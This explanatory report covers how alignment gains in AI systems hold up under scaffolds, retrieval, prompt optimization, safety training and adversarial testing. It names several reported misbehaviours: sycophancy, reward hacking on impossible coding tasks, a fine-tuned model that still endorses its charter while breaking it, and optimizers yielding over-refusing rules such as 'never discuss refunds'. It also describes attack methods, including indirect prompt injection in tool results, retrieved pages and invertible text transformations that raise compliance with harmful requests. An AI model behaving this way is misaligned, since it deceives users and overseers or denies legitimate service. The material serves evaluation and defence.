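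The shop's tester should therefore test the model on the form of answer that customers will receive. A multiple-choice test of whether the model would "(A) refuse or (B) approve" a refund may give a very different rate of false promises from a test in which the model writes the reply.

### Opposite movements on one benchmark

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points. The individual models moved much further.

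| Non-sycophantic answers | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

The changes for Opus and Llama are too large to be due to chance. Each model answered about 500 items per configuration, so even if the two sets of answers were independent samples, both changes would be more than five standard errors from zero. Map-reduce also narrowed the range of the models' scores from 38 points in direct calls to 16, with four of the five models scoring between 29% and 34%.

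Gringras looked for a cause in the questions that the models wrote for their workers. When those questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus mentioned these details in half the items and Llama in a quarter, which fits the direction of their changes. But DeepSeek mentioned them most often (58%) and lost only 4.2 points. The explanation is tentative, because Gringras did not plan this analysis in advance and the items on which a model repeats the user's opinions may be harder in other ways.

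### How much depends on the scorer

An early version of Gringras's paper scored the free-text answers on XSTest and OR-Bench with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The program agreed poorly with the language-model judge that replaced it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 answers (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It tended to misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance.

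Gringras then compared five exploratory findings under both scorers, and only one stayed essentially the same. Map-reduce reduced refusals of harmless requests by 15.3 points under the program and 13.7 under the judge. Under the judge, an apparent 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline items became a 3.6-point rise, and the estimated rate at which information leaked through intermediate calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. An apparent 28.6-point drop in a measure of agreement vanished, and a supposed distinction between three types of model held only partly. A keyword scorer is especially risky in this design because scaffolds change the length and formality of answers even when the decision to refuse stays the same.

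The judge's reliability is better supported but still uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, agreed with it on 94.7% of a large sample. GPT-5.2, rescoring a much smaller sample, agreed with it much less on this benchmark (kappa 0.49) than on BBQ or TruthfulQA (both above 0.9). There is no blinded human scoring to resolve the uncertainty.

Unreadable answers can also distort a comparison. Gringras counted a multiple-choice answer as unsafe if the program couldn't extract a letter from it, although an unreadable reply is a different problem from a biased or sycophantic one. For Opus, extraction failed in 0.3% of direct calls and 5.7% of map-reduce runs. Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks with those answers included and 10.7 without them.

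The study also has a conflict of interest, because Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy items. All models ran through the same code, and the average map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points without Opus, so the main result doesn't depend on including Opus. Small choices in the prompts or the answer extraction could still favor Opus, and only a replication with an independently built pipeline would rule that out.

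The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy. Gringras calls these proxy properties and didn't test whether models deceive or help with weapons. The results are a good reason to test those behaviors in several scaffolds, but they don't indicate how much a scaffold would change them or in which direction.

### When the scaffold adds retrieval

Gringras left out web search and document retrieval to keep the comparison simple. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini on requests that a model should refuse, first without retrieval and then in agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. They also tested the agents with added safety prompts that told the model to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer afterward.

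Averaging the published refusal rates over the five models and the two tests of harmful requests gives this picture:

| Configuration | Refused | Refused with safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 90% | Not tested |
| Wikipedia agent | 71% | 79% |
| Web agent built with Agno | 69% | 78% |
| Web agent built with AutoGen | 72% | 81% |

Retrieval lowered refusals by about 20 points, with little difference between using Wikipedia and using the whole web. Safety prompts partly worked, recovering between 39% and 52% of the loss. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety falls as access to outside sources widens and that safety prompts fail to prevent it. Both claims are stronger than the table supports.

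The study also comes close to measuring retention. Besides the ordinary open models, it tested versions altered to remove the tendency to refuse. On one of the tests, the ordinary Qwen model refused 96% of harmful requests and the altered version refused 6%, a difference of 90 points. The ordinary model refused 55% when run as a web agent. The altered version was tested only without retrieval, so the study can't show how much of the 90-point difference would remain in the same agent.

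The agents differed from the plain models in several ways at once, including framework, prompts, tools and retrieved text. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these differences in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests from a public benchmark with 1,405 real web pages, then tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), in good but imperfect agreement with human raters (kappa 0.74).

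| Condition | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No web page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page fetched in an earlier turn, before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Relevant page fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Irrelevant page fetched in response to the harmful request | 1.72 |

Most of the increase appears when the page is in the prompt, without any tool. Fetching the page as part of the harmful request adds about 0.2 points. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it afterward. The control agent, which fetched irrelevant pages using the same tool and request format, produced no more harm than the model without a page. So retrieval alone didn't increase harm in this experiment; harm rose when the page was about the same subject as the request.

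Even pages that warned against the harmful behavior raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. In one case, a page with emergency instructions for fire wardens led a model to comply with a request it had refused without the page. The harmful details in such answers often were not on the page. When the researchers masked the subject-specific words but left the warnings in place, the models refused again. They conclude that the harmful content comes from knowledge the model already has, which a relevant page activates.

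This affects the choice of fix, because a filter on retrieved documents can't remove content that the documents don't contain. When Nawal and colleagues screened the pages with Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, it flagged only 18.8% of the pages that warned against the behavior. Filtering the answers worked better. It reduced the share of harmful answers to 5.1% with retrieval and 3.6% without it, but had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%.

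The size of the effect varies widely between models. Pages with warnings raised the scores of the four Qwen models by an average of 0.70 points and those of the other four open models by an average of 0.20, with no increase for Gemma. Among six closed models, scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models, and by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3. The effect of timing was also reversed for DeepSeek-V3, which gave more harmful answers when it had fetched the page in an earlier turn. The experiments used supplied pages, so they don't measure what happens when an agent chooses its own sources, and they don't show how newer models behave.

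### One scaffold in three models

The same fix can also have different effects in different models. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with verification support, which is anything in an answer that helps the user check it, such as stated assumptions, a confidence level or a source.

Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this property after auditing 16 benchmarks for eight features of interaction, such as asking for missing information and remembering what a user said earlier. None of the 16 scored verification support, and only τ-bench earned even partial credit for letting users steer how the system works. Outside coders rated the benchmarks and agreed closely (kappa 0.87). The lack of verification support is less surprising in tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU-Pro. The researchers acknowledge that they took the eight features from research on how people use computers, and that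 a list from another field would reveal different gaps.

In the experiment, three models answered medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts. One was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three told the model either to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to add verification support. This produced 180 transcripts. Two coders who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each transcript 0, 1 or 2 for verification support. The table shows the average scores for questions that left out important details. Each average is based on 12 transcripts.

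| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan first | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt brought all 12 of Claude's transcripts to the maximum and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama gave the most support with the plain prompt, but its differences could be due to chance because there were so few transcripts.

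GPT-4o's result is worth rechecking. An illustration in the same paper, separate from the blinded test, shows the model responding to the verification prompt with its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to check the answer. Before concluding that a fix doesn't work in a given model, a tester should confirm that the instruction reached the model in every run.

### Whether to rely on averages or on single configurations

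Gringras argues that developers need to test each configuration they deploy, and the sycophancy results strongly support this. A developer who read only the average across the five models would expect map-reduce to change sycophancy by less than half a point, but would get far more sycophantic answers with Opus and far fewer with Llama. The robustness rankings of code agents also changed with the scaffold, which further supports testing each configuration.

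Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. These figures are limited evidence that scaffolds don't matter. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they will always explain much of the variation, and the figure for scaffolds is small partly because opposite effects cancel out.

Averages are useful too, because they draw on more data and so are less noisy. With 500 items per configuration and a starting rate of 90%, Gringras could reliably detect only drops of about 5.8 points or more in a single model on a single benchmark, and many purposes require detecting smaller ones. Testing every combination also produces false alarms. The study compares three scaffolds with direct calls on 23 pairs of model and benchmark, which makes 69 comparisons. About three of these would look significant at the usual 5% level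 even if no scaffold had any effect. Averages also help with models that nobody has tested yet. Map-reduce lowered the overall score of four of the six models by at least 6 points and raised the other two by less than 1, so a developer about to use it with a seventh model has reason to worry.

Model developers have begun to report their own comparisons between scaffolds. DeepSeek (2026) includes one in its evaluation of V4.1-Flash, alongside benchmarks of coding and office tasks. The comparison measures task success, not alignment, and DeepSeek is evaluating its own product.

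Averages are most useful for deciding which configurations to examine, and a direct test is needed for the one that goes live. Suppose the shop is choosing between its current scaffold, one with an added critic and one with the planner. The tester runs each with and without the prompt line about checking the purchase date:

| Scaffold | Without the fix | With the fix | Alignment gain | Retention |
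|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 5% | 15 points | |
| Critic added | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 53% |
| Planner and workers | 26% | 22% | 4 points | 27% |

Retention is low in both new scaffolds, but for different reasons. The critic already catches many of the false promises that the prompt line would have prevented, so adding the line prevents fewer of them, and the combination has the lowest rate of the three. With the planner, false promises are common and the line hardly reduces them. If the developers find in the logs that the planner never passes the line to the workers, they can add it to the workers' prompts and run those two cells again.

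## Experiments that test prompt optimization and safety training off their training data

The shop's developers wrote by hand their line about checking the purchase date. They could also have a program write it, or train the model to behave differently. Both methods learn from a limited set of examples, so the improvement may depend on something that only those examples share.

### How a program writes a prompt

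A prompt optimizer rewrites a pipeline's prompts to raise a score on example data. TextGrad, GEPA and the optimizers in DSPy, a framework for building pipelines, all do this. They search in different ways, but a typical run looks like this:

1. Run the pipeline with the current prompt on a small batch of examples.
2. Score the replies with the oracle.
3. Ask a language model what went wrong and have it edit the prompt.
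4. Score the edited prompt on separate validation examples, and keep it if it does at least as well as the old one.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

System-level preference training changes the components instead of their prompts. A person or a model compares two final replies from the pipeline, and training makes the components more likely to produce the preferred reply.

Suppose that every false promise in the shop's example data went to a customer who mentioned that the item was unopened. An optimizer could propose either of these rules:

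- **Narrow:** "If the customer says the item is unopened, refuse a refund after 30 days."
- **Broad:** "Compare the purchase date with the current returns policy before you say anything about a refund."

Both rules remove every false promise from the examples, so they get the same score from the optimizer. But the narrow rule doesn't cover a customer who insists on a refund because the kettle was a gift, and it becomes wrong when the shop cuts its returns window to 14 days.

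*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair of rules for an object-counting task. The broad rule is to list each item before giving the total. The narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables, which helps only when a question mentions tomatoes.

### Prompts tuned on one dataset and used on another

In 2023, most researchers working on prompt optimizers assumed that a pipeline would run on the same kind of data used to optimize its prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*. They used GPT-3.5 and APE, an optimizer that has a language model propose prompts from examples and keeps the best prompt. For each of 30 pairs of datasets from six tasks, they optimized a prompt on one dataset and tested it on the other.

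They also tuned a prompt on the target dataset itself and tested both prompts there, which controls for the difficulty of the target.

| Tuned on → tested on | Score of this prompt | Score of a prompt tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Flipkart (customer reviews) | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| Flipkart → Yelp (customer reviews) | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| MNLI → ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 45.4 | 46.0 |
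| OpenbookQA → SocialIQA (common sense) | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| DROP, number answers → DROP, text answers | 20.1 | 63.1 |

The choice of tuning data hardly mattered on ANLI, even though ANLI was built to be difficult for models. The two sets of reviews look much more alike, yet prompts lost 7 to 11 points when moved from one to the other. The similarity of the datasets' words and labels generally matched the losses for reviews, but not for every task. The prompt tuned on OpenbookQA, which had the most varied wording, did best on all three common-sense datasets, including the two it wasn't tuned on. That is a reason to give an optimizer varied examples, though three datasets are weak evidence.

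Comparing tuned prompts with simple handwritten ones shows when tuning did harm. On DROP questions with text answers, a handwritten prompt scored 37.1, 17 points more than the prompt tuned on number questions. On OpenbookQA, the handwritten prompt scored 60.0 and a prompt tuned on SocialIQA scored 71.2, so the gain from tuning carried over.

To improve transfer, Li and colleagues used inputs from the target dataset without their correct answers. They labeled each input with several tuned prompts, kept the labels on which enough prompts agreed, and tuned a new prompt on both datasets. This raised the Flipkart score from 78.4 to 80.5. On DROP's text answers, the score rose only to 27.7, still below the handwritten prompt's score, because just 3.7% of the labels that passed the agreement check were correct. If all of the shop's candidate prompts lead the model to please insistent customers,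 their labels will likewise agree on false promises. A tester who adopts this method also needs another shifted set, because the optimizer has seen the first one's inputs.

### What TextReg measures and what it gains

Fu and colleagues give the problem a formal definition. Let L be the average loss of a prompt *p*, such as its rate of wrong answers. The generalization gap is

Δ(p) = L_shifted(p) − L_train(p)

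and prompt distributional overfitting occurs when optimization lowers L_train but raises Δ.

If we treat the original set as the training data, the shop's original fix counts as overfitting under this definition, even though it reduced false promises on both sets. It cut them from 20% to 5% on the original set and from 30% to 21% on the shifted set. The gap between the sets therefore grew from 10 to 16 points, and that 6-point increase equals the lost gain. The tester also needs a held-out set of the same kind as the training data, because otherwise the gap includes ordinary overfitting to the particular training examples.

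Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to prompts that become longer while their rules become narrower. They combine the two in a measure of inefficiency:

I(p) = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

Scope is a rule's average relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the inputs the system should handle. A hypothetical 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 would score 10, and a 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 would score 150. Fu and colleagues never calculate this score, because nobody can observe scope directly.

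Their program, TextReg, uses approximations instead. It discards feedback that concerns style or seems to fit only particular examples. After each edit, it checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20% and uses a language model to judge whether the rules became narrower. If either happened, TextReg requests a shorter or more general version that still makes the correction.

This could cause trouble in a safety prompt. A rule about customers who try to redirect a dead relative's refund applies to very few conversations, so its scope is close to zero, but it may prevent serious harm. TextReg lets necessary corrections override brevity, but it first applies a filter that treats a link to "rare edge conditions" as evidence against keeping a piece of feedback. Developers who use such a program should protect such rules from deletion.

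In the main experiments, the optimizers tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on school arithmetic problems. The shifted test sets contained logic puzzles with five or seven objects and arithmetic problems from two other collections. Each optimizer used 36 training examples and ran four times per task.

TextReg's largest gains in accuracy were 11.8 percentage points over TextGrad and 16.5 over REVOLVE, an optimizer that also tracks how replies change between steps. Both gains were on Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model. In the TextGrad comparison, the unoptimized prompt scored 57.0%, TextGrad's scored 46.1% and TextReg's scored 57.9%, so nearly all of the 11.8 points came from avoiding the loss of accuracy that TextGrad caused. In the REVOLVE comparison, the unoptimized prompt scored 50.5%, REVOLVE's scored 38.7% and TextReg's scored 55.2%.

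Averaging the published scores over four models and the four sets of larger puzzles gives a more representative comparison:

| Prompt | Average accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| Unoptimized ("think step by step") | 53.3% |
| TextGrad | 53.2% |
| MIPROv2 (from DSPy) | 54.1% |
| REVOLVE | 54.8% |
| TextGrad with about as many model calls as TextReg | 57.9% |
| TextReg | 60.2% |

TextGrad improved accuracy on new three-object puzzles, from 91.0% to 92.2% on one kind and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the other. On the larger puzzles its average gain was zero, but individual results included a gain of 18.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B on one set and a loss of 10.9 points for Phi-3.5-Mini on another. We can't calculate retention from these figures because the three-object scores came from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B.

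Extra computation explains much of TextReg's advantage over TextGrad, because TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the model that edits the prompt. When TextGrad made a similar number of calls and used them to choose among eight candidate edits at each step, TextReg's average lead fell from 7.0 to 2.3 points.

The change of model matters too. Fu and colleagues optimized the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B answering the questions, then tested them on other models. On one set of seven-object puzzles, TextReg beat TextGrad by 10.3 points on Llama 3 8B. When both optimizers tuned their prompts on Llama 3 8B, the lead was only 3.2 points, mainly because TextGrad did much better. Much of TextGrad's apparent failure on harder puzzles therefore came from moving its prompts to a different model.

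Prompt length is a useful warning sign but doesn't fully explain differences in accuracy. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while average accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. REVOLVE's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens compared with 160) but less accurate (43.9% compared with 47.0%).

### From right answers to safe ones

The optimizer experiments of 2023 and 2026 measured task success. When an optimizer is used to write a safety prompt and its score counts only false promises, it may produce an instruction such as "never discuss refunds". Both the example data and the shifted set should therefore include customers with valid refund claims.

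Testing an optimized safety prompt also requires stricter data separation than testing a handwritten one. The optimizer reads some examples, uses others to choose between prompts, and may indirectly fit both. The final test items must therefore be absent from both groups and from the records developers use to decide when to stop. Because each run can produce a different prompt, the tester should repeat the whole optimization several times and compare every resulting prompt with the original.

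Suppose three runs produce prompts with these rates of false promises:

| Prompt | Original set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 20% | 30% |
| Run 1 | 4% | 12% |
| Run 2 | 4% | 27% |
| Run 3 | 5% | 15% |

The alignment gain on the shifted set is 18 points in run 1, 3 in run 2 and 15 in run 3. On the original set, the second prompt looks as good as the first.

System-level preference training needs the same experimental design, with repeated training runs in place of repeated optimizations. The alignment studies described next involve single models, so they can't establish how well such training generalizes in a whole pipeline.

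### Safety training when some harms are rare

Among those studies, the curriculum experiment by Kumar and colleagues is the clearest example of a gain that held outside the training data. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. Standard DPO presents the pairs in random order. Their curriculum first sorts them by difficulty, using the model's answer to each prompt before training. A pair counts as easy if that answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one.

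Training then runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. DPO limits how far a model can move from a fixed reference model. In the curriculum, the model from each stage becomes the reference for the next, so later stages can build on what the model has already learned.

All three models had lost their built-in safety training before the experiment, so their results before training serve as a baseline. Averaged over the models and three outside benchmarks, they gave harmful answers to 85% of requests before training, 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after the curriculum. Standard DPO therefore greatly reduced harmful answers to requests unlike its training data, and ordering the examples reduced them by another 13.6 percentage points.

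Kumar and colleagues sorted the requests by type of harm to test whether the extra gain depended on familiar subjects. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test requests. On these rare types, the curriculum cut harmful answers from 29.7% under standard DPO to 7.5%, a similar proportional reduction to that on the common types (16.5% to 4.4%). For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

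These types of harm were rare in the training data but still present. The right response was also much the same for all of them, so learning to refuse one kind of harmful request helped the model refuse the others. The shop's assistant has a harder task because it must refuse some refund requests and grant others that are nearly identical.

The experiment also shows why developers should read their preference data before they train on it. A language-model judge classified 82% of the preferred responses in one of the two public datasets as unsafe, because people had chosen the less harmful of two harmful answers. Kumar and colleagues removed such pairs and used the cleaned data for every method, so the cleaning doesn't explain the curriculum's advantage.

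### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Some developers hope to cover cases missing from the training data by teaching a model the reasons behind its rules. In alignment midtraining, they train the model on documents that describe how it should behave, usually after general pretraining and before fine-tuning. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on models with up to 110 billion parameters.

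In the main setting, the model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The documents describe dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews and ignores cost. Fine-tuning examples demonstrate five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appear only in the documents.

Midtraining on the charter documents did not improve how well models followed the five clauses demonstrated in fine-tuning, but it helped somewhat on the two clauses that fine-tuning left out. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two in 53% of tests, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses but contained no worked examples.

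In a second setting, the models learned an invented version of Python. The longer fine-tuning went on, the less often they used the rules missing from it.

**A few conflicting examples.** Baines and colleagues also prepared 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice. After training on the charter documents and these examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of tests where the charter and the lowest price conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

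Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining isn't robust to small errors in later training. A more charitable interpretation is that the model learned a reasonable lesson from the 164 examples, since they were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that showed which goal takes priority, and all of them favored price. Either way, developers would face the same problem, because they may not know that their data contains such examples. If 2% of the shop's fine-tuning conversations show employees granting late refunds as a favor, the model may learn that the policy is optional.

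Ordinary conversation didn't reveal the change, because the model that now chose the cheapest crew still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Similarly, a tester who asked the shop's assistant whether it follows the returns policy could get a reassuring answer from a version that breaks it. The test has to include cases where the policy conflicts with something else, such as a customer's wishes.

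Most results in the study come from a single training run, so the 11-point gain for Gemma could be partly due to the random seed. A fall from 90% to 13% is much harder to attribute to chance, and the researchers found the same sensitivity in models of other sizes and with different amounts of midtraining.

Other groups have reported mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that documents about a model's principles improved its behavior in unfamiliar agent tests, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when a model was later trained to reason. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the groups used different documents, models and later training. Baines and colleagues tested public methods and note that AI companies may have more effective ones.

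### When a model learns a new form of input

A model can also learn to work with unfamiliar inputs without applying its safety training to them. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, using rule-based, invertible transformations of text. Because the transformed text was unlike ordinary language, they first adapted each model to it by fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt. They then compared the model's behavior on original and transformed versions of the same items.

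GPT-4.1 mini produced these results after fine-tuning:

| Test | Original inputs | Transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), correct | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science), correct | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic), correct | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests), harmful answers | 13.3% | 74.3% |

Task scores changed by at most 9.7 points, but harmful answers rose by 61 points. Fine-tuning had already made GPT-4.1 mini somewhat worse on the original inputs. Before fine-tuning, it gave no harmful answers on those inputs and scored 79.3% on MMLU.

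Each test used only 100 items. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the rise in harmful answers is roughly 61 ± 11 points, so safety almost certainly got much worse. The evidence that task success held is weaker. The same calculation gives an MMLU loss of 9.7 ± 14 points, which is compatible with no loss or with a loss of more than 20 points. Comparing the scores item by item would probably narrow both intervals.

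**Harmful examples in the adaptation data.** The fine-tuning data for these results included some transformed harmful examples, which may have taught the model to comply. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B by removing them. With the harmful examples included, harmful answers rose from 3.7% on original inputs to 67.7% on transformed ones. Without them, harmful answers still rose from 1.7% to 40.3%, an increase about 60% as large, while the three task scores changed by no more than 3 points. This result doesn't establish how much of the increase would remain for GPT-4.1 mini.

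The researchers also sorted the replies from one of the Llama runs without harmful examples. The model complied with 41% of the harmful requests, refused 10% and gave an unclear reply to 49%, so refusals had become rare even among replies that didn't provide harmful help.

The effect varied among commercial models that learned the transformation from examples in the prompt. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.3 Instant mostly refused, often by switching back to plain English, and complied in 1% of cases in the run whose responses the researchers sorted. Other unwanted behavior also increased. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini agreed with a user's stated view instead of giving the reference answer in 70.3% of transformed items, up from 56.0%, and chose a stereotyped answer without evidence in 28.7%, up from 7.3%.

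These results don't measure how often customers would encounter such failures, because customers rarely write to a shop in transformed text. The design also lacks a comparison with versions of the models that were adapted in the same way but had no safety training. If such a version of GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 75% of the transformed requests, the safety-trained model's 74.3% would mean that almost none of its alignment gain remained. If the rate without safety training were 95%, the training would still prevent about 21 harmful answers per hundred transformed requests.

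The shop could run a more realistic version of this experiment when it expands to Portugal. The developers would fine-tune the assistant on ordinary Portuguese conversations about deliveries and product sizes. The tester would then compare both languages on two sets of messages, one with routine questions and one with invalid refund requests from insistent customers. If the assistant answers the routine questions equally well in both languages but makes more false promises in Portuguese, the developers need to add Portuguese refusals to the training data, along with valid refund requests so the model doesn't learn to refuse everyone who writes in Portuguese.

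## Prompts generated to make the system fail

Most of the tests described so far fixed a shift in advance and then measured its effect. The code rewrites, for example, were random and did not depend on the agent's responses. Adversarial generation searches for failures, usually by using the system's earlier replies to decide what to try next. If the shop's assistant gives inconsistent answers when a customer mentions a gift, the tester writes ten more messages about gifts. This can show that a gain is brittle in ways nobody thought to test, but the results depend on which system the tester searched, which generator they used and how long they searched.

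### The search loop

The tester starts by stating the unwanted behavior and the limits on inputs. For the shop, the unwanted behavior is promising a refund that the current policy forbids. The customer may write anything up to 300 words but can't change the policy or the order record. If the order record could be changed, a generator could get the system to promise a refund by changing the purchase date so that the policy allowed it.

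Limits on the generator can also cover hints. The grading rules in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) penalize a generator for suggesting the tested behavior to an autonomous agent, because the test is meant to show what the agent does unprompted.

```
for each scenario:
    history = empty
    repeat until the budget is spent:
        candidate = generator(behavior, limits, scenario, history)
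        if candidate breaks the limits:
            count the attempt and try again
        result  = run the whole pipeline on candidate
        verdict = oracle(result)          # separate from the generator
        add candidate, result and verdict to history

rerun the failures, and have people check a sample
merge near-duplicates
add similar cases in which the requested action is correct
```

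The oracle should be separate from the model that writes the messages, because a model that does both jobs may misread the policy in both. The search results will also include good replies that the oracle wrongly flags as failures. If the assistant makes a false promise in 0.5% of attempts and the oracle wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, about two thirds of the flagged replies will be good ones.

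*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) checks its generated scenarios with scripts and a language model. People then review the scenarios alongside records of three commercial agents attempting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the checking model and one of the three agents, which could favor it if the checks removed scenarios it misunderstood.

The last step balances the set, so that a system can't get a perfect score by refusing every request. For the shop, the tester can pair each invalid request with a nearly identical valid one, such as the same message sent on day 20 instead of day 35.

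### From human writers to automated auditors

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a web platform where people tried to write examples that a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. The writer immediately saw how the model classified each example, and other people checked the ones it seemed to get wrong. Researchers could then train a stronger model on the results and start another round.

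When people wrote examples to fool a model, confirmed model errors made up 33% of the examples for text inference and 44% for hate speech. Models that scored above 90% on two standard inference sets scored no higher than 50% on the later adversarial rounds. The hate-speech project also kept its data balanced. For about half the entries in its last three rounds, the writers made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label.

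Paying people to write adversarial examples is expensive. An adversarial example for natural language inference cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an example in two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool.

Newer tools use a model to write the prompts. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the resulting conversation. The first release tested 14 models using 111 short instructions about what to investigate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for a model to recognize as tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of one behavior and measures how often and how severely it occurs across generated scenarios. The published results cover four behaviors in 16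 models.

A generator rewarded only for making the system fail tends to repeat the first trick that works. For variety, a tester can sort the possible messages into a grid by product type and argument type, and keep the most effective message in each cell. Bloom has a separate stage that generates varied scenarios. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines scenarios from Bloom and Petri with handwritten ones, and people review every machine-generated scenario before it enters the set.

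The instructions given to an auditor can affect the results as much as the system under test does. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with two auditor models and the same two target models throughout. One behavior they tested for was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible coding task. When the auditor could read records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four auditor-target pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this increase. Giving it a real codebase to draw on lowered the score for one pair from 4.8 to 1.3.

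A search that breaks can also make the target look well behaved. In one reported run, the auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no test took place, and the target received the lowest possible score for misbehavior. Testers should count such runs separately.

### Attacks hidden in tool results

An agent with tools also reads text that its user didn't write. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that text, for example in a product review that a shop's assistant retrieves. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests such attacks in simulated environments with office, messaging, travel and banking tools. It pairs each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, which produces 629 security cases.

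A program checks the final state of the environment, such as whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. They also measured whether the agent still completed the user's task, since attacks can fail when the agent is not very capable. The more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

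AgentDojo was designed to let testers add new attacks. A tester writes a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for the marked places, while the tasks and oracle stay the same. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) described more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defense that makes the agent ignore all third-party instructions would lower its task success on AgentDyn.

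The largest recent search of this kind was a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model confirmed that the agent's final reply didn't reveal it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

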